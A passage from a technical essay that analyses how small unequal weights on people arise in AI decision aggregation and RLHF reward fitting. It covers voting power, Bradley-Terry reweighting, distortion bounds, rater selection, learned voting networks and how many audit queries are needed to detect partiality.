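HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* assumes that h is 1 for household consumption and cites estimates of 1.3 and 1.5. Ana gets no more than 50.2 units at any of these values, but the values describe how people feel about their consumption as a whole, which an AI system will rarely be dividing. Suppose that Ana and Ben each already consume £30,000 a year, that their utility is the logarithm of their total consumption (h = 1), and that the system has £100 to share between them. An extra pound adds about 1.01/30,000 to the weighted sum if it goes to Ana, and 1/30,000 if it goes to Ben. Giving the next pound to Ana adds more until she has received £300, which is one per cent of her starting consumption, so she gets the whole £100.

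If the system had £1,000 to divide, Ana would get about £652 and Ben £348. Raising h to 1.5 only reduces the amount Ana receives before Ben gets anything from £300 to £200. When the amount at stake is small compared with what people already have, their utility is almost linear over that range, so a slight extra weight can decide who gets all of it. Many of the things an AI assistant might allocate, such as a discount or the last free appointment, are probably small in this sense.

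The effect of extra weight depends on the shape of the utility function. *Portfolio Choice of Spouses with Heterogeneous Risk Preferences over Shared Household Consumption* (2026) works out how a couple would split their wealth with the exponential utility −exp(−Ac)/A, where A measures aversion to risk. If both spouses have the same A, the favoured one gets half the wealth plus ln(w₁/w₂)/(2A). This bonus is the same however much there is to share. With A = 0.01 per unit, one per cent extra weight adds about half a unit. With A = 0.0001, it adds nearly 50 units, which is almost all of Ben's half if the couple have only 100.

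In the same model, the more risk-averse spouse gets less even when the weights are equal. Someone whose A is one per cent higher than their partner's gets about 49.75 units out of 100. An auditor who assumed both were equally risk-averse could mistake this for a slightly lower weight.

### Which decisions flip

In a choice between two options, the size of the weights matters less than whether they line up with what people want. Let gᵢ now be what person i gains if the system chooses the garden instead of the playground, with a loss counting as a negative gain. Rescale the weights so that their average is 1, which changes no choice. For any two lists of numbers, the average of the products equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far the two lists rise and fall together. It follows that

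weighted gain per person = average gain + covariance of weights with gains.

When the weights are equal, only the average gain remains, so the covariance captures the whole effect of partiality. *Welfare Assessments with Heterogeneous Individuals* (Dávila and Schaab, 2022) uses such a covariance to separate redistribution from efficiency in economic policy. It converts everyone's gains into units of consumption, then shows that planners who add up welfare in different ways disagree only about the redistribution term.

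A covariance is the correlation between two lists multiplied by both standard deviations, and a correlation is always between −1 and 1. So if the weights have a standard deviation of 0.01, they can flip a choice only when the average gain is less than 1% of the standard deviation of the gains, which measures how strongly people disagree about the choice.

The two courtyard profiles illustrate the rule. When one of three people has a weight of 1.01, the standard deviation of the rescaled weights is 0.0047.

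| | Near-tie | Original profile |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from the garden | −0.0017 | −0.067 |
| Standard deviation of gains | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Largest average loss the weights could overturn | 0.0027 | 0.0030 |
| Does the choice flip? | Yes | No |

In the original profile, the playground's lead is more than twenty times too large.

How often close decisions arise depends on people's preferences. Suppose the gains are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, so that neither option is better on average. The weighted and unweighted totals are then both normal, with a correlation of 1/√(1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the weights. By a standard formula, they have opposite signs with probability arctan(s)/π, which is close to s/π for small s. Weights with a standard deviation of 0.01 flip 0.32% of decisions, or about one in 314, whatever the size of the group.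 Ana's weight of 1.01 among three neighbours flips about one in 670, which would mean about 15 wrong decisions in ten thousand such courtyards. Flips are rarer if most people prefer the same option.

Weights that are related to preferences are much more dangerous in large populations than unrelated ones. Suppose a million people choose between a garden and a playground, and each gains 1 from getting their favourite and loses 1 otherwise. Half have a weight of 1.01 and half 0.99. If the weights are unrelated to preferences, each person moves the weighted difference by 0.01 in a random direction. These moves mostly cancel, leaving a typical shift of 0.01 × √1,000,000, or 10 votes.

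Now suppose that 60% of the people with extra weight want the garden, compared with 39.9% of the others. The playground has 500,500 supporters and the garden has 499,500, but with the unequal weights the garden wins by 500,505 to 499,495. The weights have the same standard deviation as before, but they move the difference by about 2,000 votes, two hundred times as much. A system that gives slightly more weight to long messages would have this effect if people who write long messages also tend to like gardens.

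Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves a general version of the cancellation. His planner adds up utilities with equal weights because nobody knows the correct ones. The correct weights are independent random numbers with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of at most σ. On a 0-to-1 scale, the chance that the planner's choice falls short of the true optimum by more than δ per person is below p if the population is larger than

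8σ²/(pδ²).

Here the roles are reversed, since equal weights are the standard and the system's weights vary. This makes no difference for a choice between two options, because the argument limits the gap between the two sums. With σ = 0.01, p = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, the formula requires 80,000 people. In a larger population, there is a 99% chance that the average loss is below 0.001, a tenth of the ceiling for groups of any size.

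The errors cancel even when they are large. In one of Pivato's examples, the correct weights have a standard deviation equal to their average, and the planner observes everyone's utilities with noise. With 600,000 people, there is a 99% probability that the planner's result falls short of the best by no more than 1.1% of the full range of utilities.

Random weights cancel only if they are independent of one another and of what people want, and if there are few options. A bias towards a type of person fails both kinds of independence. A system that can search a huge number of options can find one that happens to benefit the people with extra weight, as it did when it divided 100 units with linear utility and gave them all to Ana. Random weights don't cancel in that case, because the person with the largest weight gets everything, however many people there are.

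### When people vote

Extra weight changes the outcome of a vote in jumps. Suppose n people vote for one of two options, nobody abstains, and the option with more weight wins. Ana's vote has weight 1 + k, where k is between 0 and 1, and everyone else's has weight 1. As in the earlier examples with three and four neighbours, whether k matters depends on whether n is odd or even.

If n is odd, the extra weight never changes the outcome. The number of other voters is then even, so either they split equally and Ana's vote decides the outcome even without the extra weight, or one side leads by at least two votes, which is more than Ana's total weight of 1 + k.

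If n is even, the others can't split equally. When they are one vote apart and Ana supports the smaller side, equal weights would give a tie, but 1 + k is more than 1, so Ana wins. She can't overturn a lead of three or more. Her extra weight therefore decides every tie in her favour and has no other effect. Ties are also the cases in which anonymity and neutrality can't both hold if one option has to win.

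If an even number n of people each vote by tossing a fair coin, the chance of a tie is the number of ways to pick n/2 people out of n, divided by 2ⁿ. For large n, by Stirling's formula for factorials, this is approximately √(2/(πn)). That is about 8% for 100 voters and 0.08% for a million.

This gives Ana far more than one per cent extra influence. The lawyer John Banzhaf argued in the 1960s that a person's voting power is the ability to affect a decision, which can differ greatly from the number of votes the person holds. His measure, which Banzhaf (1968), in *One Man, 3.312 Votes*, applied to American presidential elections, is the fraction of all possible voting combinations in which a person could change the outcome by changing their own vote. Counting combinations in this way for Ana and the other voters gives:

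| Voters | Chance of a tie with equal weights | Ana's voting power | Each other person's voting power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 4 | 37.5% | 75% | 25% |
| 10 | 24.6% | 49.2% | 21.9% |
| 100 | 8.0% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.08% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The second-last column compares how often each voter is decisive. Ana is decisive whenever the others are one vote apart in either direction, which is twice as likely as a tie. Another voter, Ben, is decisive only if the two sides are less than one vote apart without him, so the remaining n − 2 voters must go against Ana by exactly two votes. Dividing the first probability by the second gives Ana 2(n − 1)/(n − 2) times as much power as anyone else. With two voters, any extra weight makes her a dictator. With four, she has three times as much power as anyone else, and in a large electorate about twice as much.

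The value of k doesn't appear in this formula, so a weight of 1.000001 has the same effect as a weight of 1.99. In a weighted sum of utilities, by contrast, reducing the extra weight reduces the number of decisions it can flip.

A voter can also have some weight but no voting power. *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work* (Gelman, Katz and Bafumi, 2004) describes four jurisdictions with 12, 9, 6 and 2 votes. Any two of the first three have a majority, so each of those three has a voting power of one half, and the fourth has none. The article *Voting power* gives a real case from the early European Economic Community, where Luxembourg had one vote, every other country had an even number, and a proposal needed 12 votes to pass. The other countries' votes in favor always added up to an even number, so they could never total 11, the only total at which Luxembourg's vote would have made a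 difference.

Courts have accepted the distinction between weight and power. Banzhaf reports that New York's highest court ruled against two county voting plans that gave representatives different numbers of votes. The court held that what matters is a legislator's ability "to affect the passage or defeat of a measure", and it required the counties to produce a mathematical analysis of their plans.

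Gelman and colleagues object to the coin-tossing assumption. If people voted independently and at random, the winner's percentage margin would shrink in proportion to 1/√n. In state results from American presidential elections between 1960 and 2000, the best-fitting power of n was −0.16 instead of −0.5, and other elections in the United States and Europe showed a similarly weak relationship. National and regional swings move many voters in the same direction, so large elections are much less close than they would be under independent random voting. This makes the chance of casting a decisive vote roughly proportional to 1/n.

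This makes a considerable difference to Ana. Suppose forecasts for an election with a million voters give one side 52% of the vote, with a standard error of three percentage points. The probability of a tie is then about one in 94,000, compared with one in 1,250 under coin tossing. Banzhaf answers such objections by saying that his measure describes inequalities built into the rules, not how people use their votes. He compares it to measuring a rope's strength at its breaking point. Both positions are useful for judging an aggregator, because his measure shows that the rule treats Ana differently and the forecasts show how often anyone would suffer from it.

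Important elections can end in ties. In 1800, Thomas Jefferson and Aaron Burr received the same number of electoral votes, and the House of Representatives took 36 ballots to elect Jefferson (Xia, 2020, *How Likely Are Large Elections Tied?*). Xia shows that if n voters rank the options at random, the chance of a tie for first place shrinks only as 1/√n under most common voting rules, even with more than two options, unless the number of voters makes a tie impossible.

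Ties can be more common when small groups choose from long lists than in national elections. In real ranking data that Xia examined, ties occurred in 1.6% of cases under the Borda rule, which awards points for each place in a ranking, and in 31.3% under the veto rule, which chooses the option that the fewest people rank last. The veto figure was higher mainly because some groups had more options than voters, so several options had no last-place votes. An AI system that used the veto rule to help five colleagues choose among twenty restaurants would need a tie-break every time, because at least fifteen restaurants would have no last-place votes. Giving one colleague's vote extra weight wouldn't break the tie, because it would only count more heavily against the restaurant that colleague ranked last.

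## How do unequal weights get into trained systems?

Training can give people unequal weights even if every developer wants to treat them equally. In RLHF this can happen when developers decide which raters' answers to collect and keep, or later, when model fitting combines those answers. A neural network that learns from examples how to count votes can also treat the same vote differently depending on who cast it.

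### One score for everybody

RLHF developers usually fit the reward score r to raters' comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, in which a rater chooses answer x over answer y with probability

σ(r(x) − r(y)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 raises it to 73% and a lead of 3 to 95%. The developers look for the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) explains that this assumes all raters share the same underlying preferences, so it makes no difference who gave which answer.

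If that were true, disagreement between raters would be random error, and more data would average it out. When raters want different things, the fit still returns a single score, but that score is generally not the average of their utilities. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, show this with two types of people. In one version of their example, a new style of answer benefits 70% of people by 1 and costs the other 30% a loss of 3. The average effect is

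0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2,

so people would be better off without it. But the fit uses only their choices, and the new style wins this share of comparisons:

0.7 × σ(1) + 0.3 × σ(−3) = 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 ≈ 0.526.

The fitted score is about +0.10, the value that σ maps to 0.526. A model trained on that score would adopt the new style.

The error comes from the shape of σ, which flattens as differences grow:

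| Utility difference | Chance of choosing the preferred answer | Points above 50% | Points per unit of utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 2.5 | 25.0 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 45.3 | 15.1 |
| 10 | 100.0% | 50.0 | 5.0 |

Each unit of utility counts about 0.65 times as much (15.1/23.1) for the people who lose 3 as for those who gain 1. With that weight, the sum becomes 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.65 × 3, which is positive. A larger loss would hardly help the minority, because each person can reject the new style at most 100% of the time. If each of them lost 1,000, the average effect would be −299.3, but the new style would still win 51% of comparisons.

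Much smaller differences in strength produce weights like Ana's. Near a utility difference of 1, someone whose preference is 7% stronger than another person's gets about 1% less weight.

### Who counts for less

Aouad and colleagues' Proposition 1 extends this to many answers. It assumes that each answer has measurable features, that a person's utility is a sum of those features multiplied by personal coefficients, and that the feature differences between the paired answers follow a normal distribution. The fitted coefficients are then proportional to a weighted average of everyone's coefficients. A person's weight in this average is the mean, over all comparisons, of

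p(1 − p),

where p is the probability that the person picks the first answer. This is the variance of a yes-or-no choice. It is 0.25 for someone who might as well toss a coin and 0.0475 for someone who is 95% sure to pick one side, so people with strong, consistent preferences count for less.

The proof uses the average of each feature difference multiplied by the probability of choosing the first answer. At the best fit, this average must be the same for the predicted probabilities as for people's actual choice probabilities. If the differences are normally distributed, Stein's lemma converts both averages into coefficients multiplied by the average of p(1 − p), the slope of σ.

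Another example from the same paper has two features, called detail and warmth here. Half the raters gain 2 from each unit of detail and lose 1 from each unit of warmth. The other half gain 1 from each unit of warmth and don't care about detail. On average, raters gain 1 from each unit of detail and nothing from warmth, because their views on warmth cancel out. If the two feature differences are independent and have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of p(1 − p) is 0.141 for the first half and 0.207 for the second. The raters who dislike warmth therefore have 0.68 times the weight of those who like it. The fitted score should ignore warmth, but instead rewards it at about 23% of the rate for detail.

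In the setting that Aouad and colleagues study, a very strong preference gets a weight roughly inversely proportional to its strength. Its pull, which is weight multiplied by strength, therefore levels off instead of disappearing. Their statement that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most goes too far. Suppose that the utility differences between answers have a standard deviation of 1 for Ana and 3 for Ben. Ben's weight is then 0.56 times Ana's, but his pull is still 1.7 times hers. However strongly he felt, his pull could never exceed about 1.9 times hers.

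Whether Ben gets too little weight or too much depends on the normalisation. A plain sum of these utilities would give him three times Ana's pull, and variance normalisation would give them equal pull, so RLHF falls in between. The unit of utility comes from people's inconsistency, so a difference of 1 means only that someone picks their favourite 73% of the time. A rater with mild preferences can therefore look identical to one with strong preferences who clicks carelessly.

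This re-weighting doesn't break anonymity. The fit uses comparisons without names, so the scores would stay the same if Ana and Ben exchanged all their answers, and a name-swap test wouldn't detect the re-weighting. The re-weighting becomes a bias between groups if, for example, older raters tend to have firmer preferences than younger ones.

### What comparisons can't reveal

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) showed that the standard fit in RLHF behaves like the Borda rule rather than simply averaging people's utilities. An answer's Borda score is the share of its pairwise comparisons that it wins. At the best fit, each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. A higher reward score always predicts more wins against the same mix of opponents, so the reward scores rank the answers in the same order as the Borda scores.

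As a result, influence can depend on which answers the developers happen to show. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. If all three appear equally often, B wins a larger share of its comparisons than A does, because it always beats C. If C makes up less than a fifth of the answers shown, and A and B appear equally often, A wins the larger share. Whether the larger or the smaller group gets its favourite therefore depends on how often raters see C, which nobody ranks first.

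*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) raises a similar concern about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting the same statistical model to users' votes. The leaderboard shows new and highly ranked models more often, and Gölz et al. find that rankings of this kind can be very sensitive to which pairs of models users see.

Their main result is that some of the loss is unavoidable. They put utilities between 0 and 1 and let a number b measure how reliably people choose what they prefer, so that someone picks x over y with probability σ(b × the utility difference). If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

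(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)),

however many people take part. Distortion is again the best average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves. The limit is about 1.08 for b = 1 and 2.5 for b = 5.

The proof takes b = 5, a long list of answers, and a population split into two groups. About 2.5% of people get a utility of 1 from one special answer and 0 from the rest. The other 97.5% get 0 from the special answer and 0.01 from each of the others. People in the minority nearly always pick the special answer when it appears, while people in the majority pick against it only slightly more than half the time. These effects cancel, so every pair of answers splits 50–50. The special answer has an average utility of 0.025 and the others have 0.010, but no method can identify the special answer from these choices, because they would look the same if everyone were indifferent between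 all the answers.

Asking each person for several comparisons could in principle help, because the same few people would keep choosing the special answer. But Gölz and colleagues show that the limit still applies to any method, including RLHF, that rarely selects an answer that loses a majority vote against every other answer.

RLHF's worst-case distortion is also higher than the minimum possible. For large b, it is at least about b, which is twice the minimum. It can grow exponentially with b when training has to keep the model close to its original behaviour, as it does in practice. Nash learning from human feedback, an alternative to RLHF, achieves the minimum with or without this constraint. It looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats in more than half of comparisons.

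A system can do well on average and still serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) prove in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the same limit applies to each group separately if nothing the system knows about its users predicts what they want. If the system does have predictive information, it can give different people different answers. Their method does this for groups that may overlap, such as older people and coffee lovers, and ensures that no single mixture of answers would be much more popular within any group than the answers it gives.

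They tested it on real people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure the results. The average distortion for the worst-served group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the utility that its own best fixed mixture would have provided, instead of 78%. Much of the improvement probably comes from being able to serve different people different coffees. The method wouldn't help Ana, Ben and Chloe, because they can't each have a different project in one courtyard.

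### The sign estimator

Aouad and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by making an assumption about how people differ. Their method, the sign estimator, changes only the loss function, the formula that measures how badly the scores fit the data. The usual formula fits the scores to the size of each majority. The sign estimator instead fits the order of the scores to as many individual choices as possible, regardless of how far apart the scores are.

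The symmetry assumption is that for every way someone's utilities differ from the average, the opposite difference is equally common. If two answers have the same average utility, then for everyone who prefers the first by some amount, someone else prefers the second by the same amount, so their choices split evenly. If the first answer then becomes better for everyone, more than half choose it. The majority therefore always favours the answer with the higher average utility, so a method that correctly identifies the majority's choice in each comparison also ranks the answers correctly by average utility.

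The detail-and-warmth population is symmetric, so with enough data the sign estimator would correctly give warmth a score of zero. In the 70–30 population, which isn't symmetric, the harmful style wins 52.6% of comparisons, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as RLHF. One comparison per person isn't enough to tell whether a population is symmetric, since the 50–50 splits in Gölz and colleagues' example could come from a symmetric population or a very lopsided one.

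To test the method, Aouad and colleagues simulated 200 people, each based on a real American's answers to about 500 questions. They asked the language model GPT-4o-mini how likely each persona was to prefer one answer to another, for 43,834 pairs of answers. They used these probabilities to estimate a utility function for each persona and treated the average of these functions as the truth.

Scores from standard RLHF disagreed with the true average on about 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator reduced this to 8%. It also reduced the angle between the fitted and true coefficients from 63 to 41 degrees, where 90 degrees would mean no relationship. The advantage grew when the personas disagreed more. With twelve times the original variance in preferences, the disagreement rate was 18.2% for RLHF and 11.2% for the sign estimator. The sign estimator also did better than a method that tracked who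 gave each answer and sorted raters into groups.

These personas didn't satisfy the symmetry assumption, so the method seems to tolerate some violations of it. But simulated raters may differ from real ones, and the original 12% could have sources other than hidden re-weighting. Each set of scores had 2,880 coefficients, which are hard to estimate from limited data. The sign estimator's error bound also shrinks only with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data.

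### Whose answers go in

Even a perfect fit would reflect any imbalance in its data. The standard formula adds one term per comparison, not per person. If Ana answers 200 comparisons and Ben answers 100, her preferences count roughly twice as much as his. If she answered 101 to his 100, she would get the one per cent extra weight from the courtyard example. Dividing each comparison's term by the number of comparisons its rater answered would remove this effect.

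Some methods deliberately ask certain people more questions. Liu and colleagues describe algorithms that choose both the next comparison and the rater who should make it, based on how much the answer is likely to improve the reward score. This makes sense if raters are all trying to judge the same thing and some are better at it. But if they want different things, it gives a larger say in the model's values to the people whose answers are likely to improve the score most.

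The choice of raters can matter as much as the number of questions. If a group makes up half of a system's users but 60% of its raters, each member has in effect 1.5 times the weight of a user outside the group. Random selection avoids this systematic bias, but chance still produces small imbalances. Suppose developers pick 1,000 raters at random from a population with equal numbers of older and younger people. The older group's share of raters will typically differ from 50% by about 1.6 percentage points, which makes one group's weight about 6% larger than the other's. Reducing the typical difference to 1% would take about 40,000 raters. Developers who know their raters' ages can correct for this by re-weighting the answers, but they can't correct for traits they haven't recorded.

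Small groups also get less precise treatment. In Brodkey and colleagues' guarantee, the error for a group shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the sample, so a group that makes up 1% of users has about ten times the error of the whole population.

Developers also discard answers, often because the answers look unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, studied how consistent raters are in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms. They counted a rater as inconsistent when the rater's scores for two very similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale, which happened for 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms. One PRISM rater scored the same exchange, a user's hello and the model's greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

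In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. The more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Somebody who applied this filter just to clean up the data would also shift weight towards people who see more harm.

The excluded raters didn't necessarily all have more permissive values. Random clicking pulls a person's average towards the middle of the scale, so if most of the prompts were fairly harmful, carelessness alone would make someone look permissive. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some of these answers don't express a preference, which would be a defensible reason to drop them. They also found that demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the inconsistency, so this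 filter probably wouldn't exclude one recognisable group. They leave open whether the filter would produce better reward scores.

Filtering and fitting can shift people's weights in opposite directions. Fitting gives less weight per unit of utility to people whose choices are very predictable, while filtering gives no weight to people whose choices are too unpredictable. A developer who used both would have trouble determining anyone's final weight.

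### Networks that learn to count votes

Unlike RLHF, which at least treats identical comparisons identically, a neural network that takes in everyone's preferences and returns a decision may treat identical preferences differently. In *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2025) trained small networks to imitate three perfectly anonymous voting rules: plurality, Borda and Copeland, which picks the option that beats the most others in head-to-head majority votes. They simulated elections with up to 77 voters and seven options, using four generation methods to check that the results didn't depend on one kind of electorate.

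The comparison covered three designs. A multilayer perceptron takes the ballots as one long list of numbers and has separate parameters for each voter's place in the list. A convolutional network treats the ballots as an image and detects patterns among neighbouring ones. The third design turns each ballot into a vector, averages the vectors and computes the winners from the average.

To test anonymity, Hornischer and Terzopoulou took 400 profiles and put the voters in each one in 50 random orders, passing a profile only if the winners never changed. The perceptrons and convolutional networks failed often, even though they were very good at imitating the voting rules. In a separate check on plurality voting, they picked exactly the right winners in about 95% and 97% of new profiles. In most cases, the networks violated neutrality even more often than anonymity. Every network satisfied Pareto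 efficiency perfectly, so an auditor who tested only for efficiency would have approved them all.

Adding copies of the training profiles with the voters rearranged, to teach the network that order doesn't matter, did not reliably improve anonymity over adding the same number of new profiles. Adding copies with the options relabelled did not reliably improve neutrality either, but it did reduce the amount of original data needed. For some designs, training on 10% original profiles and 90% relabelled copies gave nearly the same accuracy as training on originals alone.

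The researchers then stopped using existing rules as examples and trained networks directly on the axioms. For anonymity, they penalised a network whenever rearranging the voters changed its output. They also penalised violations of Pareto efficiency and other axioms. This is the percentage of profiles that passed the anonymity test when every ranking was equally likely:

| Network | As trained | Averaged over relabelled options | Averaged over random reorderings of options and voters |
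|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 77.8 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| Convolutional network | 85.2 | 92.2 | 86.0 |
| Network that averages over voters | 100 | 100 | not tested |

For the last two columns, the researchers ran a network on several versions of the same profile and averaged its outputs. Averaging over every order of the voters would guarantee anonymity, but the experiment's maximum of 55 voters can be ordered in about 10⁷³ ways. The researchers tried 120 combinations of voter and option orders, which wasn't enough.

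Hornischer and Terzopoulou point out that the test is strict, since a profile fails if even one of its 50 reorderings changes the result. The perceptron scored 77.8%, so 89 of the 400 profiles failed. If each of them failed on a single reordering, 89 of the 20,000 reorderings, or 0.4%, changed the result. If they failed on more, the share could be many times higher. The percentages therefore measure how many profiles had some partiality, not how strong it was. The failures probably cluster in close elections, where a slight preference for one place in the list is enough to change the winner.

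The network that averages over voters passes every time because its design leaves it no way to fail. It computes

f(P) = g((h(P₁) + h(P₂) + … + h(Pₙ))/n),

where h turns one ballot into a vector and g turns the average into a set of winners. If Ana and Ben exchange ballots, the same vectors go into the average in a different order. This also cost little in other respects. After averaging over relabelled options, its mean score across five axioms was 87.6%, within about one percentage point of the best established voting rule in the comparison.

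These networks had at most about two million parameters, so their failure rates are weak evidence about large language models. The same problem could easily occur in large language models, though, because a model that serves several people reads their messages in some order. With three neighbours, a developer could run the model on all six orders and average the results, but with ten people there would be about 3.6 million orders.

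Even with averaging over voters, the function h can give some kinds of ballot more influence than others, although it treats identical ballots equally. If it received whole messages instead of rankings, it could learn to favour forceful ones, like the name-blind system described earlier. RLHF has the same weakness. Its fit is also a sum that ignores names, but it gives people different weights depending on how firmly they choose.

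### Arbitrary without intent

Unlike deliberate favouritism, these unequal weights arise without anyone intending them, and often without anyone knowing. A person can count for less because of the curve in a statistical model, because too few similar people happened to be among the raters, or because a network learned to rely slightly more on one position in a list.

A developer might defend some of these effects afterwards. Damping strong preferences, for instance, stops a few fervent raters from outweighing everyone else. But that argument only supports damping in general. It doesn't justify giving the people who lost 3 exactly 0.65 times the weight of the people who gained 1, instead of 0.5 or 0.9. Unless someone can defend that number, the weight is still at least partly arbitrary.

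## How small a partiality can a statistical audit detect?

The smallest partiality an audit can detect depends mostly on how consistently the system chooses and how close to a tie the auditor can bring its decisions. An auditor can find a one per cent extra weight in about ten questions if the system is perfectly consistent, but the same search can take hundreds of thousands of questions if its choices are noisy.

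### A system that answers consistently

Suppose an AI system always picks the option with the larger weighted sum of benefits, and let w be Ana's weight relative to Ben's. The auditor offers a choice between 1 unit of benefit for Ana and x units for Ben. The system picks Ana's option if x is less than w and Ben's if x is greater, so the value of x at which it switches equals w, the exchange rate between them.

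If the auditor is confident that w lies between 0.5 and 2, the efficient method is to try the midpoint and halve the interval after each answer. Here are some of the steps when Ana's weight is 1.01:

| Question | Ben's benefit (x) | Choice | Remaining interval for w |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | Ben | 0.5 to 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.875 | Ana | 0.875 to 1.25 |
| 3 | 1.0625 | Ben | 0.875 to 1.0625 |
| 7 | 1.0039 | Ana | 1.0039 to 1.0156 |
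| 11 | 1.0105 | Ben | 1.0098 to 1.0105 |

After the seventh answer the interval no longer contains 1, so the auditor knows that the system favours Ana. After k questions the interval is 1.5/2^k wide, so 11 questions narrow it to less than 0.001. Making it ten times narrower takes only three or four more questions. An auditor who had to write all the questions in advance would need 2,047 of them to get the same precision as those 11.

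Bounding the partiality takes even less work. If the system picks Ben's option when x is 1.01 and Ana's when x is 0.99, Ana's weight is within one per cent of Ben's. If there is no agreed unit of benefit, the auditor can repeat the search with Ana's and Ben's preferences swapped and take the square root of the ratio of the two rates, as in the front door example.

A single wrong answer can ruin the estimate. If the system had mistakenly picked Ana's option on the first question, the auditor would have searched between 1.25 and 2 and estimated a weight of about 1.25. The only sign of the error would have been ten answers in a row in Ben's favour.

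### A system that answers with noise

Consider a system whose choices follow the logistic curve σ used in RLHF. One option gives Ana a benefit of s and the other gives Ben the same, where s is measured in units of the system's noise. If Ana's weight is 1 + e and Ben's is 1, her option leads by se, and the system picks it with probability

σ(se) ≈ 1/2 + se/4.

With s = 1 and e = 0.01, this is 50.25%. The auditor has to distinguish that from 50%, and the number of choices required follows from three facts:

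1. With equal weights, Ana's share of N independent choices has a standard error of 0.5/√N.
2. A test at the 5% level raises an alarm when her share is more than 1.96 standard errors from one half.
3. For an 80% chance of an alarm (80% power), her expected share has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that threshold.

So se/4 must equal 2.8 × 0.5/√N, which gives

N ≈ 31/(se)².

| Ana's extra weight | Choices needed, s = 1 | Choices needed, s = 10 |
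|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,100 | about 30 |
| 5% | 12,600 | 130 |
| 1% | 314,000 | 3,100 |
| 0.1% | 31 million | 314,000 |

Halving the weight gap quadruples the number of choices needed to detect it. A smaller audit is nearly useless for finding a small gap. With 10,000 choices at s = 1, the auditor would detect Ana's one per cent gap only about 8% of the time, while a perfectly fair system would fail the same test 5% of the time.

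Larger stakes make partiality much easier to detect, provided that they stay balanced. At s = 10, the system would almost never turn down a benefit for Ana that left nobody else worse off, but it still picks her option over Ben's only 52.5% of the time. When one option leads by 3 units of noise, each answer gives less than a fifth as much information about the weights as it would in a near-tie with the same benefit for Ana.

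This has a limit if the noise grows with the stakes. A system that misjudges every benefit by about 10% will make larger errors about larger benefits, so s levels off at roughly 10 and the auditor still needs a few thousand choices.

The formula also assumes that the answers are independent, but a language model may give nearly the same answer every time it sees the same scenario. If an auditor collects 100 answers per scenario and their correlation within a scenario is 0.05, the audit needs about six times as many answers as the formula gives. If a system always gives the same answer to the same wording, repeating that wording adds no information. Its answers may also change with the wording for reasons unrelated to Ana or Ben.

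Small presentation biases matter too. If the system picks the first option 51% of the time, and Ana's option always comes first, the result looks like 4% extra weight for Ana at s = 1. Putting each person's option first equally often removes this error.

If N choices split evenly, the 95% confidence interval for e is about ±3.9/(s√N). When s = 1, that is ±3.9% after 10,000 choices and ±0.7% after 314,000.

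### Exchanging names

A name-swap test seems to avoid these calculations, because one changed choice proves partiality if the system is consistent. But how much can an auditor conclude if no choice changes?

If a random swap changes the choice with probability p (the violation rate), the chance of seeing no change in N independent swaps is (1 − p)^N. This chance falls below 5% when p is above about 3/N, so an auditor who sees no change can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/N. For 1,000 swaps, that bound is 0.3%.

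This is a limit on how often swaps change decisions like those in the sample. Turning it into a limit on Ana's weight requires knowing how common near-ties are. If people's gains from one option over the other are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero, exchanging Ana's and Ben's preferences among n people changes the choice with probability of about

(e/π)√(2/n).

For three neighbours and a weight of 1.01, that is 0.26%, which is below the 0.3% limit. The 1,000 clean swaps show only that Ana's extra weight is below about 1.2%.

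If most people in the sample agree, the conclusion is far weaker. Suppose the average gain from the better option is 1.5 times the standard deviation of the gains, so about 93% of people prefer it. Ana's weight then changes the result of only about one swap in 11,000, and 1,000 clean swaps cannot rule out an extra weight of roughly a third.

With a noisy system, the choice often changes even when the weights are equal. Suppose Ana wants the garden and Ben the playground in the first version of each pair, with equal stakes of s = 1, and the auditor exchanges their preferences for the second. These are the possible results:

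| | Ana gets her choice both times | Ben gets his choice both times | Same project both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Ana's weight is 1.01 | 25.25% | 24.75% | 50% |

The choice changes in half the pairs whether or not the AI is partial, so the auditor has to count how many changes go in each direction. Detecting this difference with 80% probability takes about 157,000 pairs, or 314,000 choices, the same number as without pairing.

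Pairing is still worthwhile because it cancels a bias towards either project. A bonus for gardens multiplies Ana's odds of getting her way in the first version and divides them by the same factor in the second, so the ratio between the first two columns depends only on the weights. However, a large bonus makes changes rarer, so the audit needs more pairs.

### When nobody knows whom to suspect

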